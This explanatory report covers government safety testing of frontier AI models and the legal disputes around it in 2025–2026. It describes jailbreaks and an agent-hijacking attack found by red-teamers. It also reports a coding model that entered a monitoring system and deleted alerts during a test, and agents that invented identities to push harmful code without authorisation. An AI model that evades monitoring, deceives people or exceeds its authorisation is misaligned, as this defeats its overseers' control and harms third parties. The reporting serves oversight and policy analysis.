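OpenAI's work with UK AISI on biological safeguards began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The early rounds used o3 and an older set of safeguards. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI supplied the specific biological queries that both institutes used to test its safeguards, so the governments were partly checking protection against dangers the company had chosen. The British testers had access to more material, including OpenAI's policy on biological content and the written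 reasoning of the model that monitors conversations. They found the seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent over four rounds of testing and patching.

CAISI found a different kind of weakness in the same product, ChatGPT agent. It used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the version OpenAI had already released. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team discovered two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The full attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

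Both institutes had early access to GPT-5 and tested its cyber, biological and chemical abilities as well as its safeguards. The British team found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI was treating the model as High in biology and knew about the jailbreak when it released GPT-5. In the system card it published that day, the company wrote that the attack "is being patched".

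OpenAI argued in its defence that anyone developing the attack would have set off many alerts and lost their account before finishing. UK AISI's testers worked with account bans switched off and could read the monitor's reasoning, advantages a real attacker would not have. The argument is reasonable, and the institute broadly supported it. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the work, and that by the end a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many alerts. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI responded to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining parts of its classifiers.

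Neither company mentions delaying a release because of these tests. Both published their accounts on 12 September 2025, and the two institutes directed readers to them. NIST (2025) credited the research with concrete security improvements but left the companies to describe them. Most of what the public knows about the government testers' findings on all three models therefore comes from the models' developers.

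### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but limited it to a small group of industry partners because of its skill at hacking. UK AISI published its own evaluation about a week later, according to HEAL Security's *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype*.

The first part of the evaluation used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines.

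To measure that, the institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an industrial control system. The failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

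The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the limits of these results. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. They concluded that, once inside, the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but they could not be sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

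The results also depend on how many tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) the tester lets the model use. The institute allowed up to 100 million per attempt, and the model was still improving at that limit. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) reported the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders would have to use more tokens looking for flaws than attackers use exploiting them. This matters for setting thresholds because a model's failure on a test with a fixed token budget does not show that a richer attacker would fail too.

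A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, since no model had completed it before. By mid-May, a regulator relying on the April report would have had an outdated picture of the model.

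There is no public evidence that the British test changed Anthropic's plans. The company announced its restrictions before the institute published its results, although the institute may have shared them privately earlier. The test was more useful to people outside Anthropic, because the company had a commercial interest in describing its model as exceptionally powerful, and the institute, a government body without that interest, confirmed much of the description. The institute had also run OpenAI and Anthropic models through the same simulation, so their results could be compared directly. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires developers to use a common test.

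### When a developer said no

In September 2026, UK AISI lost early access to an Anthropic model for the first time. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although it had let similar US organisations do so. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which drew on a Financial Times story, described fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among US developers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported worries in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with Anthropic.

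Anthropic's reason is unclear. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed out that the company had also limited the previous model, Mythos 5, to selected US organisations, yet had still let UK AISI test it. In 10 of the 122 runs in those tests, AI agents took actions that the testers had not authorised, and 17 of the 19 such actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the developer's cyber safeguards. Anthropic accepted that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some outside cyber tests. These events may have influenced its decision about Mythos 5.1,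 but there is no direct evidence of this.

Later that month, on 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share them with the British institute until US officials had reviewed them. By then the federal government was reviewing major models before release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited Politico's report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy was fairly recent, since the two countries had tested Claude Opus 4 together in May 2025.

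If a tester loses access to a model before release, it misses its best chance to get safeguards changed before anyone can misuse the model. It can still study the model later, but by then people are already using it.

### The British bill

The British government had planned to put its arrangements into law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its programme, the new Labour government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

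The British government had not introduced the bill by the end of 2025, so UK AISI tested Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 without any legal right to access them. A law could have made access a condition of selling a model in Britain. But it might not have settled the dispute in September 2026, because American companies would have faced a British legal duty that conflicted with a request from the White House.

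### What a veto would add

Supporters of testing by agreement can point to its speed. The US institute had access to new models under its 2024 agreements while California was still debating SB 1047 and the EU's drafters had barely started. The agreements are also easier to change than a statute.

Governments also have knowledge that companies lack. Anthropic wrote that governments bring expertise in intelligence analysis and in how particular attackers operate, and CAISI can test a model against classified information that no company could lawfully see without clearance. OpenAI has made a similar case for a federal testing system led by a stronger CAISI, arguing that no state can fully match the federal government's expertise, resources and access. That argument may be sound even though OpenAI would also benefit from dealing with one federal tester instead of several states.

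Cooperation is harder to replace. OpenAI switched off its account bans for the British testers, built special versions of its system for them, and let them read its monitor's reasoning. Anthropic gave them a list of its known weaknesses. Companies might share much less with an agency that could use the same material to block a product or fine them, because their lawyers would want to review every disclosure. By May 2026 nobody had tested whether they would, because the European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

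The argument against testing by agreement is that it lasts only as long as the developer wants it to. An institute that needs access to the next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company over the current one. That may be why the fullest accounts of the 2025 tests appeared on the companies' websites and described problems the companies had already fixed. UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview shows that a tester can publish independently, but it largely confirmed what Anthropic had already announced. Publishing a finding that a developer disputed, just before a launch, would have been a harder test of the institute's independence.

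A voluntary system also misses the companies that most need checking. xAI had no published agreement with CAISI when it released Grok 4. It signed one only after other leading developers had been submitting models for more than a year.

A legal right of access would deal with refusals like Anthropic's without giving the tester a veto. It would not have changed what happened with GPT-5. The British testers had the access they needed, found a way past every safeguard, and reported it to OpenAI, which released the model anyway. Only a power to hold back the release could have changed that, and a sensible regulator might not have used it, because the attack was difficult to build and OpenAI was likely to notice someone trying.

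## January to May 2026: cybersecurity thresholds and the first complaint under SB 53

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. CAISI and UK AISI had early access, but neither could block its release. California could seek a penalty afterwards if OpenAI had broken its own safety framework, and within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had done so.

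### Why OpenAI treated the model as High

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the same kind of reason that the company gave for its biology decisions in 2025. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but it could not rule this out. It had concluded from past cyberattacks that attackers need three skills to do severe harm: finding advanced flaws, carrying out whole attacks, and doing both consistently. It had a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

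| Test | Task | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | Solve hacking challenges of professional difficulty | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in real web applications without seeing their code | 90% | 87% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out whole attacks on simulated networks | 12 of 15 scenarios | 8 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough to count as High. It tested consistency with CVE-Bench, where the new model's lead amounts to about three runs out of 102. The Cyber Range results are better evidence of a jump in capability. In one scenario the model set off so many alarms that the simulation stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. After OpenAI closed this unintended route, the model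 failed the scenario.

Other evidence suggested that the model was below the threshold. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on a separate set of multi-stage attacks, and it completed none. OpenAI also noted that its simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones, and that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

OpenAI still released the model widely. Anyone who logged in could use its hacking abilities by default, but OpenAI monitored their use and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. UK AISI took about ten hours to build a universal jailbreak against the monitoring. These safeguards were meant to stop customers from misusing the model, whereas the Midas Project's accusation concerned the risk of the model itself acting against OpenAI.

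### The disputed clause

A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards for each threshold. For models that reach the High threshold in cybersecurity, one entry reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies to "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. If it were also good at hacking, it might disable the company's monitoring or copy itself to outside computers, even while only OpenAI's staff were using it.

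The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had treated the model as High but did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deploying it. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In the system card, OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines such autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

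The phrase "in conjunction with" does appear in the framework, but in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. OpenAI can argue that the safeguard exists to deal with that risk and so applies only when the risk is present. But the column of safeguards contains no such condition, and two other passages in the framework support the Midas Project's reading. One already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards in connection with long-range autonomy if a model is High in any category, so the cybersecurity clause would add little if it depended on autonomy too. The other lists a model's lack of autonomy among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against misalignment. Under that passage, OpenAI should have argued lack of autonomy in a safeguards report, rather than using it as a reason to skip the safeguards.

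The Midas Project's reading therefore seems better, though the ambiguity OpenAI pointed to is real. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, had already read the clause the same way, but qualified this with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, however, wrote of the criteria that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

Even on OpenAI's reading, it matters whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model had not shown this in indirect tests and that internal experts agreed, but admitted that it had no robust test for it. Elsewhere in the system card, OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that CAISI had watched the model make progress over tens of hours of work. These findings don't prove that the model met the framework's definition,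 which includes tricking people where an attack requires it.

OpenAI applied different burdens of proof to cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. The two abilities overlap, since one way to reach High is to automate an entire attack. Because OpenAI could not rule out High capability in cybersecurity, it had little basis for confidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

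### What California would have to prove

To win a penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Attorney General would have to show that:

- OpenAI had used more than 10^26 FLOP to train the model, including the training of any earlier model it was built on
- the document with the disputed clause was OpenAI's framework under SB 53
- the clause applied whether or not the model had long-range autonomy, or the model did have it
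- OpenAI was using the model internally on a large scale without adequate safeguards against misalignment

OpenAI's own statements made it easier to prove the claim that its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI wrote that it monitored its staff's use of Codex only after the fact, and that this did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal use. It did think the monitoring showed that the model was unlikely to be misaligned.

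An honest misunderstanding would be only a partial defence. SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading claims about compliance, but it has no such exemption for a company that fails to follow its framework. OpenAI could therefore avoid liability for misleading claims and still be liable for the breach. A court could take the ambiguity into account when setting the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is.

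The state might have more trouble showing that it relied on the right document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the company's framework under SB 53. It repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High cyber ability almost word for word, as the second of three tiers, but omits the clause on misalignment safeguards. If this document was already OpenAI's legal framework in February, the case would probably fail. The document is undated, so it does not show whether it applied then. But OpenAI publicly defended itself by interpreting the Preparedness Framework, which it had little reason to do if a different document applied.

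The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit over the release has become public. Later in February, Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was building expertise through a new AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. State authorities had also told OpenAI of their "ongoing interest" in the safety of its products. Neither step amounts to enforcement of SB 53. The Midas Project could not go to court itself, because only the Attorney General can seek the law's penalties.

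On 1 June, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on different grounds, accusing the company of launching ChatGPT through deceptive practices and disregarding safety warnings, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration*.

### Separate frameworks for the law

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, but OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce their legal risk without weakening their existing policies. Each wrote a second document for regulators and kept the older policy as a voluntary one.

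Anthropic explained how it would comply with SB 53 before the law took effect. It was the first major developer to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published on 19 December, designated a new Frontier Compliance Framework as the company's SB 53 document. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the promises behind ASL-3, would "remain our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI made a similar distinction, writing that its Preparedness Framework also covers practices beyond what the law requires.

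This weakens SB 53 considerably. If Anthropic promised a safeguard only in its voluntary policy and then released a model without it, the Attorney General could not penalise the company simply for breaking that policy. The state would have to show that the compliance framework contained the same promise or that Anthropic had misled the public. The ban on misleading statements covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so a company could still break the law by claiming to follow a voluntary policy that it was ignoring.

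OpenAI's legal framework is also more cautiously worded. OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory". It mentions past precautionary activation but does not promise to repeat it. Its firmest commitment is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

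Keeping two documents is reasonable. If every sentence of a safety policy could lead to a lawsuit, companies would probably stop publishing ambitious policies, and the public would learn less about what companies considered good practice. The loss from separating the documents may also be smaller than it looks. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) argued that even OpenAI's more detailed policy guaranteed no safeguards, since the company's leaders can, for example, reject the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group. Still, the policy's clause on misalignment was firm enough for outsiders to accuse OpenAI of breaking it, and OpenAI's legal framework gives them less basis for such accusations.

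### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a very different version on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The table draws on *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | No such commitment |
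| Security against theft by states | A commitment at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | A threshold at replacing an entry-level researcher, and another at dramatically faster progress | One threshold, at doubling the pace of progress |
| Cyberattacks | Under assessment, with no threshold | Not mentioned |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
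| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | No separate category | A new category |
| Public reporting | System cards | Also a Risk Report every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain at least that level of protection against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors did. The changes weakened its promises about more dangerous future models.

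Anthropic's main justification was that if it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one could mean very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it. The old promise had always included an exception if competitors lacked similar safeguards, and they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. They preferred a company that admitted its limits to one that made promises it would not honour. But they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments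 without the new reports. They also thought a company that blamed competition should be pressing harder for regulation that binds everyone.

On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automated AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed that threshold. Removing it probably made little practical difference, because crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it was controlling the risks of misalignment, and it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Even so, the timing looks bad, because this was the second time in a year that Anthropic had loosened a requirement shortly before it might have had to meet it.

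The evidence that SB 53 caused Anthropic to rewrite its voluntary policy is weak. Anthropic had already moved its legal obligations into another document, so weakening the policy brought it little legal benefit. OpenAI had also narrowed its framework in April 2025, before SB 53 covered safety frameworks, by dropping persuasion as a tracked risk and moving nuclear and radiological weapons to a less demanding category. This shows that companies were willing to loosen their policies without legal pressure. There is much stronger evidence that the law led companies to keep their most ambitious promises out of legally binding documents.

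SB 53 may have preserved some coverage of cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes both, so a compliance framework has to address them. Anthropic published a framework that did so in December, two months before it removed both subjects from its voluntary policy.

SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days to explain a material change to the framework the law requires, but California has no power to reject a poor justification. Anthropic published its reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, but SB 53 did not require this because the policy was no longer the company's framework under the law.

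OpenAI promised to state its reading of the disputed clause in a future version of the Preparedness Framework, and was preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If that was the framework OpenAI had to follow under SB 53, a revision would protect later releases but would not excuse an earlier breach.

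Some policy revisions added oversight. Anthropic amended its new policy three times by the end of May. In April it gave the trust that oversees its mission the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, though it did not promise to do so.

### Claude Mythos Preview

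On 7 April, six weeks after removing cyber operations from its voluntary policy, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because of the model's skill at hacking. It gave access only to selected organisations, which could use the model to secure their software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

No law specifically required Anthropic to withhold the model. SB 53 sets no standard that a model must meet before release, so Anthropic could have offered Mythos Preview to everyone if it published its risk assessments and followed its compliance framework. That framework covers cyberattacks and may have called for some restrictions, but Anthropic would have written them itself. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks from models on the European market, but it does not specify a limited release, and the Commission could not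 impose fines until August. The New York and Illinois laws would not apply until 2027, and Congress had passed no law on releasing frontier models.

SB 53 applied to the limited release of Mythos Preview. Under the statute, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving organisations access so they could secure their own software would not fit that exception, so Anthropic had to publish a transparency report even though the public could not use the model. If it had kept the model in-house, it would have had to send California only a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

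## June to November 2026: the US government controls releases case by case

Anthropic had itself chosen to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export rules to force the company to withdraw two newer models, three days after their release. Two weeks later, at the White House's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations. The government took both steps within weeks of an executive order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. In August it completed a framework for reviewing models before release but refused to publish it.

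### Executive Order 14409

A draft of the order would have asked developers to submit their models for government review up to 90 days before public release. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued this would slow them down. President Trump called off a signing event planned for 21 May. PBS reported that he disliked the text and did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days.

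The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". This is a capability threshold set by a government, which neither SB 53 nor the EU code had included. It concerns only cyber abilities, so a model like Claude Opus 4, which worried Anthropic because of biological weapons, would not qualify because of that risk.

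The agencies also had to design a "voluntary framework" with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. The order places the 30 days before release to the trusted partners, so officials could have considerably longer before the public gets the model. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

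The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not stop an agency from using its existing powers under other laws, and the order's general provisions expressly preserve those powers. The general provisions also create no rights that a company could enforce in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warned that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department showed it did not have to rely on developers volunteering.

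### The directive against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI and private testers helped the company attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

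At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including those on its own staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

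Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. It complied under protest, writing that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

### How an export rule stopped a domestic release

The Commerce Department can restrict exports of civilian technology that has military uses. One way is to put the technology on a published control list, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have covered model weights.

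Lutnick used a quicker method, the "is informed" letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, such a letter lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The export regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"), so the letter could apply to a foreign student in California as well as a customer in Paris. American users lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from everyone else.

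The legal basis for this is doubtful. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. The bureau has treated cloud computing, which also lets customers use a machine remotely, as a service outside these rules. Under its regulations, sharing a compiled program is not a deemed export either, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. In addition, the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but his letter covered every foreign national.

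The government could reply that access to a model can be almost as good as possession. A rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese companies do this. The government's argument is stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights, because they handle the technology itself. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, saw a deeper mismatch between export law, which assumes that a controlled item moves from one country to another, and AI models, whose weights can stay on American servers while people around the world use the models.

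In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the directive a "significant new application" of export powers. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that using a model is not an export. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### What evidence the government gave

Lutnick gave no evidence in the letter, and Anthropic said that day that officials had described the problem to it only verbally. The fullest public account is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June. The company wrote that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

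Anthropic tested whether this gave an attacker anything new. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could produce the same exploit, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. These results suggest that the reported attack provided almost no uplift. They are a good reply to the Amazon report, but they do not show how far the same technique could have gone against harder targets, where Fable 5 would have had more of an advantage.

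Officials have given other reasons that are hard to reconcile. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cited an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. That reason would apply however good the model's safeguards were. The administration later said that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

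Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the administration's account to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications, but he said an "is informed" letter did not need their approval.

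Kessler's answer makes CAISI's opinion important. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had apparently prompted the directive. But this is Anthropic's summary, and CAISI could not easily have published its own. In June Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order.

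### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

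- earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release
- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic described these commitments as a continuation of nearly two years of work with the government, including its 2024 testing agreement, but the Commerce Department treated them as conditions. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Lutnick's letter of 30 June said the controls were being lifted on the basis of Anthropic's promises, including one to work with officials on how it would release current and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed, a threat that had not been attached to Anthropic's earlier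 promises to give the government access.

### GPT-5.6

On 25 June, with Anthropic's models still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it.

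OpenAI agreed and announced a limited preview the next day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. OpenAI said it accepted the limits as the quickest way to a general release. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that around 20 organisations were approved. The administration reportedly approved customers one by one, but TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* found its criteria unclear.

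OpenAI's own thresholds did not require this delay. The company reported that its strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not reach Critical in cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working exploit by itself. However, OpenAI said its tests could not capture every way of using the model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for releasing it in phases. The preview also included a cheaper version, Terra. Delaying Terra is hard to justify by its capabilities alone, because OpenAI described it as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on the market.

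Holmberg (2026) reported on 8 July, in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, that the White House had cleared the series for general release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI set the launch for the following day.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed a binding licence requirement three days after release | Asked for a limited release the day before launch |
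| Reason | None in the letter; officials later cited the jailbreak and the model's risks | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source |
| Access in the meantime | Nobody | Around 20 organisations |
| Delay to general access | 19 days offline | 13 days between the preview and the planned launch |
| What ended the restriction | A Commerce Department letter citing Anthropic's commitments | White House clearance after tests |

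### The framework that nobody outside could read

The executive order's deadline for the voluntary framework was 1 August. On 3 August the White House said the framework was complete but would not publish it. The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework, and observers had expected to see it. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

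Officials went through the document with selected companies the next day. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported what people briefed on the meetings had learned:

- A covered model is closed (its weights are not public), has "state-of-the-art" capabilities and poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions.
- Open models are exempt, and nothing in the framework restricts them after release.
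- During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment, and keep detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a near-final model gives a more accurate picture of what the public will get, but it leaves less time to fix what the testers find.

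The exemption for open models is the largest gap in the framework. Review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer cannot recall published weights. But it is harder to enforce, since many leading open models are Chinese and their developers have little reason to volunteer for an American review. This difficulty does less to justify exempting American developers.

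The secrecy also affected competition. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies had read the rules, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. A smaller developer could not find out whether its next model would need a month of review, which made it harder to plan a launch or reassure investors.

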